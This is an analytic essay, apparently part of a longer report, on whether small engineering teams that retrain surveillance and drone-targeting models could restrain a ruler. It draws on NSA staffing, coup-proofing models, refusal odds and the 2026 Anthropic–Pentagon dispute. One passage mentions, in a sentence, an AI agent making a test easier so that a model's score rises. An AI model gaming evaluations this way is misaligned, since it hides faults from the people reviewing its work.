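The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to use automation to reduce the number of people it had to trust. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor and one of its roughly 1,000 system administrators, leaked many secret documents. That August the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told a conference that it was cutting its administrators by about 90%, according to The Fiscal Times. That would have left about 100. Alexander argued that machines would probably do some of people's jobs better, such as transferring data and securing networks. The agency said the effort had begun before the leaks and had sped up since, according to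 a Reuters report quoted by the blogger leroyhurt (2013).

The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed with the NSA's aim of trusting fewer system administrators, but doubted that it could get anywhere near a 90% cut. He asked in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins* (2013) whether any administrator believed that software could do 90% of the job, and predicted that an agency with so many computers would always need thousands of administrators. He called limiting the number of trusted people the best defence in *Protecting Against Leakers*, and criticised Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, for starting too late.

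The NSA drew up 40 measures to tighten control over access, and the Pentagon's inspector general audited seven of them, according to FCW's *Watchdog* (2017). Government Executive (2017) reported that the agency had carried out four. It had planned a new system, assessed how many administrators it had, required two people for access to its machine rooms and made administrators log in with a second form of proof. But it had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access (more than an ordinary user has) or the number authorised to transfer data, and it had not fully introduced technology to monitor what privileged users did.

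One reason may be that the NSA didn't know how many people had privileged access to begin with. Motherboard reported that the agency had no reliable list of them in 2013. Privileged users are a wider group than system administrators, so the agency could have cut many administrators and still failed on this measure.

Schneier's 2013 doubt about automation is weaker now because AI agents can do much more of an administrator's work. But agents wouldn't have fixed the missing list, because people can keep their passwords after software takes over their jobs, and somebody has to set up the agent and control what it may do. An assessor should ask for a list of every account that can change the training data, the test images or the released model, and compare it with the number of people the owner claims to rely on. The list can be short, as Clearview's lawyer counted only three employees with the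 highest level of access to its photographs.

Vetting a small team costs very little. Schneier puts the cost of a top-secret clearance at about $4,000, so clearing 12 people would cost about $48,000. The delay is a more serious problem, because checks slow hiring and so make team members slower to replace. Clearance also doesn't guarantee that someone can be trusted, since Snowden had one.

An owner who trusts the team less may need a larger one, because requiring two people for sensitive actions adds work. Schneier says that this rule can double staff costs, but the increase depends on where the owner applies it. If the partly automated drone team had two people do all the release work, it would need another 100 hours a week and grow from 12 people to 15. If the owner wanted two trusted people present at all hours, the minimum needed for coverage would rise from five people to ten.

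### Why rulers may prefer less able people

A ruler who has to trust a few people might want them to be both loyal and good at their jobs, but economists have argued that these qualities work against each other. According to the political scientist Scott Gehlbach, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* proposed the first formal model of this. Their main argument, which Sonin explained in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), is that able subordinates tend to see when the ruler is weak and then switch sides.

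In a simplified example with invented numbers, a rival asks an adviser to betray a ruler who is equally likely to survive or fall. The adviser gets 1 for ending up on the winning side, 0 for staying loyal to a ruler who falls, and −3 for betraying a ruler who survives. Suppose the adviser believes the ruler will fall, and is right with probability *q*. Betrayal is then worth *q* − 3(1 − *q*) on average, and loyalty is worth 1 − *q*, so betrayal is the better choice only if *q* is above 0.8. An adviser who is right 90% of the time will betray a ruler who looks weak, while one who is right 55% of the time will stay loyal because the risk of guessing wrong is too high.

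The argument assumes that the same ability makes someone both useful and a good judge of the ruler's chances. This is plausible for a minister or a spy chief but doubtful for an engineer, who can be excellent at retraining models without being any good at predicting coups. Sonin calls the argument a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is not much use for precise forecasts.

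Another model fits engineers better. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, describes a game with many periods. In each period, the ruler hires a subordinate who is either competent or incompetent at some task, such as running the economy. The subordinate then chooses how loyal to be, which affects the ruler's chance of survival. If the ruler falls, the next one may hire a subordinate who is out of work. Competent subordinates have less to fear from a change of ruler because the new one is more likely to hire them, so they do less to protect the old one. Rulers who care a lot about performance hire more competent people and lose power sooner.

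A good machine-learning engineer has other options, since a new government would also want the cameras to work and private companies pay well for the same skills. But Zakharov assumes that the subordinate's loyalty affects whether the ruler survives. One engineer on a city's face matcher would probably have little effect on the ruler's survival, at least while the system can run for years without retraining.

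Most of the evidence is about politicians. *The Dictator's Inner Circle* finds that cabinet ministers in postcolonial sub-Saharan African countries faced a risk of dismissal that rose at first and then dropped once they were fully entrenched in the regime. It argues that leaders' fear of coups can help explain why so many ministers lacked competence. But ministers can gather allies and try to take the leader's place, which a few engineers can hardly do. Gehlbach and two colleagues are working on a model in which the subordinate can try to become the ruler. It would apply better to the security chief who commands the engineers than to the engineers.

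Heavy use of the cameras could still push a ruler towards loyalists. In Egorov and Sonin's later model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but makes losing power worse. The dictator then values loyalty more than competence, which leads to worse decisions. A ruler who had used face recognition to jail thousands of people would have more to fear from losing power, and so more reason to choose engineers for their loyalty.

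### Whether AI agents let loyalists do the work

If AI agents can do the skilled work, a ruler might not need able engineers. A loyal officer with a few months' training could start the agents, read their reports and approve the new models. Zakharov's model supports this. In it, rulers hire incompetent people more often when competence brings a smaller benefit, and agents that did most of the skilled work would reduce that benefit.

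The remaining human work consists largely of the cases that software handles badly, and a test score can hide some of these. The score can rise because the test images are too similar to the training images, or because an agent has made the test easier. The average score can also rise while the model gets much worse at finding artillery at night. In each case the loyalist would see a higher score and approve the model.

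Suppose the drone team's agents produce 20 updates a week, or 1,040 a year, and 2% of them, about 21, have a serious hidden fault. An expert who catches 80% of the bad updates would let about four through, while a loyalist who catches 20% would let through about 17. These rates are guesses, but even if 98% of the agents' updates are sound, a poor reviewer could miss many more serious faults than a good one.

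A second AI system could check the work of the first, which would narrow the gap. The loyalist would still have to decide what to do when the two disagreed, and both might miss the same errors, particularly if they came from the same company. A ruler who relied on them would also have to trust their suppliers, because a loyalist would be unlikely to notice if a supplier had altered the software.

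Better agents will probably weaken the trade-off, and sooner in cities than in armies. If a city's loyalists aren't sure about a new face matcher, they can keep last year's and lose little accuracy. An army whose enemy keeps changing its equipment can't put off updating its models, so for now it needs at least a few people who can tell a better model from one that only scores better on tests.

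## Whether the team could stop the system by refusing

If everyone who retrains a system stopped work tomorrow, its models would at first work as well as they do today. They would lose accuracy gradually, which would give the owner time to find replacements. A refusal would therefore do serious harm to the system only if replacing the team took longer than the models took to become unreliable. That is almost certainly not the case for a city's face recognition, but it could be for an army's drones.

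### Replacement time against the grace period

The replacement time runs from the day the team stops work until a corrected model is in use again, so it is longer than the time it takes to hire new engineers. Once hired, they have to pass any vetting the owner requires, learn how the data and code fit together, and make every update that came due in the meantime.

Suppose a city needs three months for all this. In the earlier illustration, the cameras stopped recognising 5% of the people they could still recognise each year. In three months the recognition rate would fall from 90% to 89%, which the police might not notice.

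In the same illustration, the army's models found 70% of targets at first, and that share fell by a tenth each week. Suppose the army needs two weeks to find engineers, three to vet them and give them access, and three more before their first corrected models reach the drones. After those eight weeks, the old models would find only 30% of targets.

The table compares several owners. All the replacement times are invented.

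| Owner | Lowest useful rate | Grace period | Replacement time | Time below the useful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, losing 5% a year | 50% | Over 11 years | 3 months | None |
| City, losing 20% a year | 50% | About 2.5 years | 3 months | None |
| Army | 50% | 3 weeks | 8 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Army with a trained reserve team | 50% | 3 weeks | 2 weeks | None |
| Army that tolerates more misses | 20% | 12 weeks | 8 weeks | None |

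The sharp cut-off is a simplification, because missed targets harm an army even before its detection rate falls to the minimum it can tolerate. If 1,000 targets a week passed in front of its cameras, up-to-date models would find 5,600 of the 8,000 targets in eight weeks, and the ageing models would find about 3,600. Even the army that can tolerate a 20% detection rate would lose more than a third of its detections, which would give it a good reason to negotiate but wouldn't force it to give in.

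Timing matters as well. A refusal would hurt far more right after an enemy has repainted its vehicles than on a quiet front.

Besides withholding updates, a server administrator could shut down the machines, which would end the grace period at once. But the owner needs only one other person with the passwords and some basic knowledge to restart them, and such a person is much easier to find than a machine-learning engineer.

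The owner can also cut the replacement time in advance with written instructions, a second supplier or a few trained people in another department, and AI agents may cut it further. An owner facing a walkout might let a loyalist approve the agents' work and accept the 13 or so extra faulty updates a year from the earlier example. A ruler can threaten the people who refused or pay them to come back, in which case the replacement time is however long they hold out.

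### When automation makes the last people more valuable

The best argument that a small team has leverage comes from economics. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models work in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. It builds on Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

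Suppose an update to a drone model has four steps: labelling, training, testing and release. Each step has a quality between 0 and 1, and the quality of the update is the product of the four. One engineer has 40 hours for all four steps. Ten hours on a step gives a quality of 0.8, and 20 hours gives 0.9.

An engineer who does all four steps produces an update with a quality of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41. If software takes over labelling and training and does them equally well, the engineer can spend 20 hours each on testing and release, which raises the quality to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.52. The update is about a quarter better only because the engineer has more time for the remaining steps. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

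Better software further increases what the owner loses if the tester leaves. Suppose it brings labelling, training and release up to 0.95, and a person does the testing equally well. The update's quality is then 0.81, and the owner loses all of it if the tester leaves and nobody else can do the work. In the original process, the owner would have lost only 0.41. In a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), the economist David Autor likewise argued that when some steps become more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

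In a smaller team, more updates also depend on each person. In the drone example, 20 updates a week came to 0.3 per person in the team of 69, 1.7 in the team of 12 and 4 in a team of five.

This leverage lasts only while software can't do the final task. Suppose it can test updates, but badly, with a quality of 0.5. If the tester refuses, the owner gets an update of quality 0.43 instead of 0.81, a loss of 0.39. If the software's quality rises to 0.9, the owner gets 0.77 without the tester, a loss of only 0.04. Refusing then does about a ninth of the damage it did before, even though the tester is just as good.

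*The Last Ten Per Cent*, by Gans, describes this limit for ordinary jobs. Better automation can raise the value of the remaining workers while the firm still needs them. Once full automation becomes credible, the effect on wages is harder to predict, because a worker may contribute more but the firm also has a better alternative. A ruler's alternative is to rely on whatever the system can do without the team.

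The change could also come suddenly. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, an employer may adopt several kinds of automation at once even though the technology improves smoothly, because automating one task changes the benefit of automating the others. A team could therefore become more important for years and then lose nearly all its leverage when the owner buys one new software package.

This argument applies only partly to a coercive system. The model is about firms and workers, so it leaves out a ruler's power to imprison people who refuse. It also concerns the quality of what the team produces, which here is the next update. A city can delay that update for a year even if it depends completely on three engineers to make it.

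### The odds that enough people refuse

Even when replacing people takes long enough for a refusal to hurt, the refusal works only if enough people join it. But one person is enough to tell a journalist or a court what the system is doing.

Suppose each team member has a 5% chance of speaking out about some abuse and decides independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so is

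1 − 0.95^*n*.

| Team | Chance that at least one person speaks out |
|---|---|
| 69 people, everything by hand | 97% |
| 12 people, partly automated | 46% |
| 5 people, the round-the-clock minimum | 23% |

The 5% is a guess, but the pattern holds for any small probability. When automation cuts a team from 69 people to five, exposure goes from nearly certain to unlikely. This may be the clearest way a smaller team is a weaker check, and it doesn't depend on how fast the models become outdated.

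Stopping the work takes many more people. If five of the 12 quit, the other seven could do the 410 hours of weekly work by working 60-hour weeks for a while. At least eight would have to quit to leave fewer than five. If each person has an independent 5% chance of quitting, the chance of that is about 1.6 in 100 million.

In a team of five, the chance that three or more quit is about 0.1%, roughly 70,000 times the chance that eight quit from a team of 12. A smaller team is therefore more likely to lose most of its members at once, although it is less likely to produce a whistleblower. The owner would also have fewer people to replace.

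All these figures assume that nobody is indispensable. If only one of the 12 can convert models for the drone's chip, the team has a 5% chance of losing that ability, no matter how many colleagues stay.

The assumption that the engineers decide independently is also wrong, probably by a lot. Colleagues see the same orders and talk to each other, so their decisions are linked. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an order so shocking that each engineer has a 70% chance of quitting over it, and that each has about a 4.3% chance of quitting otherwise, which keeps the average at 5%. The probability that at least eight of the 12 quit then rises from 1.6 in 100 million to about 1 in 140.

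If the ruler picks engineers for loyalty, so that each has a 0.5% chance of speaking out, the chance that at least one of the 12 does so falls from 46% to 6%.

| Assumption about the 12 people | At least one acts | At least eight act |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 5% each | 46% | 1.6 in 100 million |
| Occasional shared outrage, 5% on average | 42% | 1 in 140 |
| All act together or not at all, 5% | 5% | 5% |
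| Chosen for loyalty, independent, 0.5% each | 6% | Practically zero |

The third row is an extreme case, but it may describe a team drawn from one military unit or one extended family. Such a team is very unlikely to produce a lone whistleblower, but if it turns against the ruler, it may do so as a group. The team's size makes no difference in that case. Anyone judging whether engineers would refuse should therefore ask how similar their loyalties are before counting the engineers.

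### What happened when people refused

There appears to be no public case of an in-house retraining team stopping work. The closest evidence comes from suppliers of surveillance and military technology whose founders, staff or managers objected to what a customer was doing. None of these refusals seems to have ended the capability.

Both founders of NtechLab, one of the companies behind Moscow's face recognition, resigned. Artem Kukharenko, who led its research, and Alexander Kabakov began discussing an end to its Russian projects after the opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020. They wanted to move the whole staff abroad, but most shareholders sided with the management, according to The Insider's *Founders of facial recognition software developer NtechLab resign*. Reuters' *Founders of AI company NtechLab say they resigned over projects in Russia* reports that one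 founder left Russia in December 2021 and the other in March 2022.

NtechLab said that its board had decided unanimously to stay and that nobody, including the founders, had used a veto. The founders said the question never came to a vote. If they did have a veto, it would have given them more power than resigning, because a company can carry on after people resign.

The cameras kept working. The 141 Moscow detentions mentioned earlier took place in 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters*, and a lawyer with the human-rights group OVD-Info called this preventive use of the cameras new. So the police were finding new uses for the system in the same year the second founder left the country.

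Moscow had little reason to fear losing one company's researchers. NtechLab still had its other engineers, and at least three more developers had supplied algorithms to the city's system. NtechLab told Reuters that it stopped supplying the metro in 2022. Even without these alternatives, the grace period would probably have protected the city, since a face matcher from 2021 would still have worked well in 2022. We can't tell from the outside whether the alternatives or the grace period mattered more.

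A foreign chip maker's withdrawal didn't stop the system either. Nvidia, whose chips speed up the face searches, stopped selling to Russian companies in March 2022, but Reuters found customs records showing that imports continued until October.

Protests by Google's employees changed what the company did, but the Pentagon got its software from others. Google was an early partner in Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced the Maven Smart System, and withdrew in 2018 after the protests. The data company Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards and is still the main industry partner, according to CSIS.

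Google later returned to military AI. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI for national security work. By August 2026 Google's Gemini was on the Pentagon's internal AI portal, and Grok and ChatGPT then joined it, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). This shows that a staff protest may not constrain a company for long, although the portal is separate from Maven, so Gemini's presence there doesn't show that Google went back to analysing drone video.

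In 2025 Microsoft cut some services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, in a dispute over intercepted Palestinian phone calls stored on Microsoft's cloud. The dispute wasn't about a perception system, but face recognition on this scale also needs a lot of storage and computing. Press exposure played a large part in Microsoft's decision. Fialkov (2026), in *בשל סערת המעקב של צה"ל*, reports that an outside inquiry into the military's use of Microsoft's technology followed an investigation by the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call.

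The Israeli military had other suppliers, and the wider surveillance continued despite what Unit 8200 lost in 2025. Google and Amazon provide the military with face recognition and other AI under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus, according to *How Silicon Valley became central to Israel's war on Palestinians* (2026), an Al Jazeera story carried by Dominican Republic Post. According to the same story, the military has reportedly used Amazon's cloud to upload millions of images of Palestinians. Jalal Abukhater of the digital rights group 7amleh said that checkpoint and roadside cameras photograph him countless times on the way to his running track.

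The row led Microsoft to announce stricter human-rights checks on contracts with security bodies and new channels for employees to report concerns in June 2026, according to Adelson (2026), in *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200*. Some employees were not satisfied. ynet's *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (2026) reports that a Microsoft technician in Italy resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and told colleagues that they had power because they build the technology. Microsoft's employees have power over the company, but much less over an army, because it can buy from Amazon instead.

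### Seven months to replace Claude

The 2026 clash between Anthropic and the Pentagon provides the best public measurement of how long it takes to replace a system, although it involved a language model rather than a perception system. The military used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to analyse intelligence. Claude summarised information and couldn't launch weapons, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, so the military had no ready substitute there.

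Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by the 27th, and it refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reports that the government had threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act. Instead, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and on 6 March ordered the removal of the company's products within 180 days.

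Estimates of how long it would take to replace Claude varied widely. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the models was simple. But a replacement needed security approval, and users had to learn which mistakes the new model tended to make. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reports that Palantir also had to rebuild parts of its software. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to another model. The longest estimate was 18 months, in Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026).

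The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude. It had planned to finish by the end of August but found Claude in too many systems, according to Jeong (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, said that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago", according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

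The military kept analysing intelligence throughout, partly because Anthropic kept supplying Claude while refusing to change its terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said troops shouldn't lose important tools in the middle of major combat, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). American forces reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran even after the government had ordered agencies to phase it out (Ticong, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, 2026).

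So the case shows how long a replacement takes when the old supplier keeps working during the switch. If Anthropic had been able and willing to withdraw Claude overnight in March, the Pentagon would probably have spent weeks or months without an equivalent on its classified networks. Analysts would have had to read more documents themselves. To use this kind of leverage, an engineering team would have to leave soldiers without a tool during a war, which Anthropic said it wanted to avoid. Many people who object to how their work is used would hesitate to do that.

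The Pentagon took the possibility of refusal seriously. The government argued in court that it couldn't rely on a supplier that might cut off access, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). At the same time, it was looking for a way to use Anthropic's new Mythos model against cyber threats. A supplier with a clearly better product evidently keeps some leverage even after a customer blacklists it.

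On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion 2–1. The majority worried that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, wrote that the law doesn't treat a contractor openly enforcing its restrictions as that kind of risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In August a judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its views.

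Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider the defense supply-risk ban, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects that the full court will probably rehear the case. A company in the United States can at least contest in court whether the government may punish it for refusing, which an engineer working for a dictator usually can't do.

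The refusal had some effect on a competitor. OpenAI signed a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting and at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility. It added surveillance restrictions after a backlash from the public and its own staff, according to Scientific American. If every capable supplier held to the same limits, the Pentagon would have to accept those limits or build its own model, which could take years.

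The Pentagon has instead made itself harder to pressure. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, and that the priority was now to have several. An owner that has been through one refusal can prepare for the next, so engineers who threaten to stop work but don't follow through may end up with less leverage than before.

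## Whether a small team is easy to capture, and whom it could turn against

A ruler who can't easily replace the engineers can try to keep them from ever wanting to refuse orders. Pay, surveillance and careful hiring all cost far less for 12 people than for a police force. But a rival can also make the engineers an offer, and rulers have often had as much to fear from their own guards as from their enemies.

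### What it costs to buy 12 people

The best-known theory of how rulers buy support is selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues set out in *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (2001). The winning coalition is the group whose support keeps a ruler in power, and the selectorate is everyone with some chance of joining it. A ruler can keep the coalition loyal with public goods such as health care, which benefit everybody, or with private rewards such as permission to take bribes, which go only to the coalition. Private rewards are cheaper if the coalition is small. If it numbers millions, each member's share becomes so small that spending the same money on public goods pleases them more.

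A ruler with $100 million a year to spend on loyalty could give 200,000 police officers $500 each, or 12 engineers $8.3 million each. The ruler wouldn't need to pay the engineers nearly that much. Giving each of them $1 million a year would cost $12 million, the same as a $60 bonus for every police officer.

Money buys more loyalty from people who are easy to replace. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that almost any Soviet citizen had a tiny chance of rising to prominence, so the leadership always had substitutes for a disloyal member of the coalition. Anyone who defected to a rival also risked losing their place to one of those substitutes. In the Growth Lab talk *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita and his co-author Alastair Smith explained that a rival can offer defectors a huge payment but can't credibly promise to keep them on afterward.

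An invented example shows how this would work for engineers. The ruler pays each of the 12 engineers $1 million a year. A rival who is certain to win offers each of them an immediate payment of $3 million. The rival will then fill the 12 jobs at the same salary by choosing at random from everyone who can do the work.

| People able to do the work | Years the jobs will last | Value of staying loyal | Value of defecting |
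|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 10 | $10 million | $4 million |
| 15 | 10 | $10 million | $11 million |
| 120 | 2 | $2 million | $3.2 million |

The engineers stay loyal in the first case because they have only a one in ten chance of keeping their jobs under the rival. In the second case they are so scarce that the rival would probably keep them. In the last case they expect AI agents to replace them in two years, so the ruler has little future pay to offer. A ruler who lets it be known that the team will soon be unnecessary is therefore giving its members a reason to take a bribe. (The example leaves out the risk that the plot fails, which would make defecting less attractive in all three cases.)

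Paying supporters too much can also backfire. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that supporters who keep receiving more than they are worth should start to wonder why, and may conclude that a purge is coming. That would give them a reason to plot first.

Some statistical evidence supports the theory, but it comes from data on whole countries. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) found that private rewards make up a growing share of what leaders provide the longer they stay in power, though the size of the coalition matters more. Engineers also probably don't belong to a winning coalition. By the theory's definition, a ruler falls if members of the coalition defect and the ruler can't quickly replace them. A ruler wouldn't fall because three people stopped maintaining a face matcher that will work for years without them. The theory therefore suggests that such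 a team would be cheap to buy, but that the ruler has little reason to pay more than a good salary.

### Watching, threatening and choosing them

A small team is also easier to watch. A ruler who wants one informer for every ten people needs 20,000 for a police force of 200,000, but only one or two for a team of 12. Threats to families are easier to organise too. If each engineer or police officer has four close relatives, the secret police have to keep track of 48 people for the team and 800,000 for the police force. But frightened engineers are likely to hide their mistakes, and the ruler needs to hear about mistakes to keep the models accurate.

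A ruler can also hire a small team entirely from a group they already trust. In *Coup-Proofing*, Quinlivan (1999) studied how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected their regimes from their own armies, and calculated how many men such groups could supply. The Alawites, the religious minority of Syria's ruling family, made up about 12% of the population. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have numbered 13.7 for every 1,000 Syrians. Keeping order by force in a conflict can take as many as 20 per 1,000.

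A team of engineers doesn't run into this limit. Saddam Hussein's tribe was about 0.1% of Iraq's population, far too few to police the country. In a country of 20 million, the same share would be 20,000 people. If one in a thousand of them could learn to retrain a model, the ruler would have 20 candidates for 12 jobs. They might not be very good, but that matters less as AI agents take over more of the skilled work.

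Hiring relatives doesn't guarantee loyalty. Saddam married two of his daughters to important officials to tie the men to him, but both later defected. Shared history may secure loyalty better than kinship. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that regimes founded in rebellion last unusually long because the leader and the commanders fought together, which makes their promises to share power believable. Engineers who had built a targeting system alongside a rebel leader might be loyal for the same reason, but they would probably expect some power in return.

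Complicity also ties people to a regime. Quinlivan describes how members of Iraq's security services knew they couldn't switch sides after what they had done. When Kurdish rebels captured a prison held by 300 secret policemen and guards, none of the defenders survived. Engineers are less exposed to such revenge, because a released prisoner who can recognise a torturer has probably never seen the person who retrained the face matcher.

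### The guard who becomes a threat

The opposing argument, which is very old, is that a guard strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow one, so weakening the guard to prevent a coup may leave the ruler unprotected. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) modeled this problem mathematically in *The Guardianship Dilemma* and concluded that the usual account overlooks the ruler's enemies. A general who overthrows the ruler inherits those enemies, so a coup is only worthwhile if the general can also defeat them.

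In their model, a general chooses between loyalty and a coup and then faces an outside threat, which could be a foreign army or a rebellion. Let *p* be the chance that the coup succeeds and *s* the chance that the army then defeats the threat. Ruling is worth 1, serving the current ruler is worth *b*, and attempting a coup costs *c*. The general attempts a coup if

*p* × *s* − *c* > *b* × *s*.

Suppose *p* is 0.8, *b* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.1. If the threat is small and the army would defeat it 80% of the time, a coup is worth 0.54 and loyalty 0.32, so the general rebels. If the threat is grave and the army would defeat it only 20% of the time, a coup is worth 0.06 and loyalty 0.08, so the general stays loyal.

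A ruler who knows how serious the threat is can limit the army's strength to a level at which it won't rebel. The danger comes when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who overestimates the threat may give the army enough strength to carry out a coup, while one who underestimates it will have a loyal army that is too weak to win. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that this dilemma weakens as the ruler's estimate gets closer to the general's.

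A perception system could widen this gap in knowledge, since it is one of the ways a ruler learns about opponents. Suppose the system detects half as many known dissidents meeting as last year. The engineers may know that the count fell because dissidents started wearing masks. A security chief who hears this first can keep it from the ruler, or exaggerate it to get a bigger budget. But someone who knows more than the ruler is only dangerous to the ruler if they can also act.

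Engineers who control updates can't act as a palace guard can, because they have no troops and a better face matcher doesn't help anyone storm a palace. McMahon and Slantchev make a similar point about submarines and fighter jets, which may help an army defeat a foreign enemy but be of little use in a coup. Engineers who maintain the models on armed drones are closer to guards. If they can also ground the drones, they could take away the ruler's main weapon on the day of a coup, though somebody else would still have to do the fighting.

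Quinlivan's distinction between two kinds of disloyalty fits engineers better. An army threatens a regime by acting against it, whereas security services can bring a regime down just by failing to do their work. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, treats this second kind as central even for armies. He argues that dictators fear competent soldiers mainly because they often keep their positions after regime change and so have little reason to save the old regime. They are reliable only when the opposition is so radical that it threatens everyone in the regime.

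Engineers probably have even less to fear from a new government than officers do, because of the outside options already described, and they might well do nothing while a ruler fell. In a city their inaction would make little difference, because the cameras would keep recognising people throughout the uprising. Paine's argument also implies that if protesters promise to prosecute everybody who worked on the cameras, they give the engineers a reason to defend the ruler.

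### Setting one guard to watch another

Rulers have long dealt with dangerous guards by keeping more than one security force. Saudi Arabia stationed its National Guard, recruited from loyal tribes, between the capital and the regular army. In Iraq, the only security chief, Nazim Kzar, almost succeeded in a coup in June 1973 despite poor organisation and little political support. In response, the regime created several agencies with overlapping duties. Quinlivan compares this arrangement to a market in which many sellers compete to supply security to one demanding buyer.

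A ruler may need a second guard force to protect him from the first. Iraq's Republican Guard had roughly one brigade when the war with Iran began in 1980, and it grew to 28. Saddam's home region couldn't supply that many soldiers, so the Guard recruited more widely. After the 1991 Gulf War, he formed a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect the regime from the ordinary one.

In Syria, President Hafez al-Asad gave his brother Rifaat command of the Defense Companies, a force created to protect airfields and government buildings. After falling ill in 1983, the president came to suspect that Rifaat wanted to succeed him. He brought other loyal units into Damascus in February 1984, and they faced Rifaat's four brigades for over a month until Rifaat backed down. Without those other units, the brother he had trusted with the command could have taken the capital.

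The statistical evidence on these methods is mixed. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état* summarises research by the political scientist Erica De Bruin, who found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who balance the army with other armed forces. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that sophisticated precautions give rulers more time but leave the risk of a coup high.

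A ruler could apply the same idea to engineers by having two teams, each testing the other's models. The protection would depend on who could release an update. Suppose a plotter has a 10% chance of winning over any one team, and the two teams decide independently. If both teams have to approve every new model, the plotter has a 1% chance of getting a bad one through. If either team can release a model alone, the chance is 19%, nearly twice the risk with a single team.

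Two teams would also weaken the engineers' leverage over the ruler, who could turn to one team if the other refused. So although a second team would make the system safer from plotters, it would make the ruler harder to restrain.

### The Soviet bomb scientists

The physicists who built the Soviet atomic bomb are a useful test because they were a technical elite that a brutal ruler badly needed. The project involved over 600,000 people in 1951, most of them miners and builders, according to the historian David Holloway in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). But it depended on a much smaller number of physicists, above all Igor Kurchatov, its scientific head, and Yulii Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory.

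The state used nearly every method of capture on them. Scientists and their families lived in closed cities with better food and clothing than other Russians. By 1953, one member of the leadership complained that these cities had become like "health resorts", according to Weapons and Warfare. Lavrentiy Beria, who headed both the project and the secret police, placed a representative in each nuclear plant to watch it. One of these representatives told Khariton at a banquet how many letters he received denouncing him, and added that he didn't believe any of them.

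After the first successful Soviet atomic test in 1949, the leading scientists received honours under a secret decree. PBS repeats a story that Beria gave the highest honours to the people he would have had shot if the bomb had failed. Holloway doubts a similar story about a written list of punishments, but thinks it shows how the scientists understood their position.

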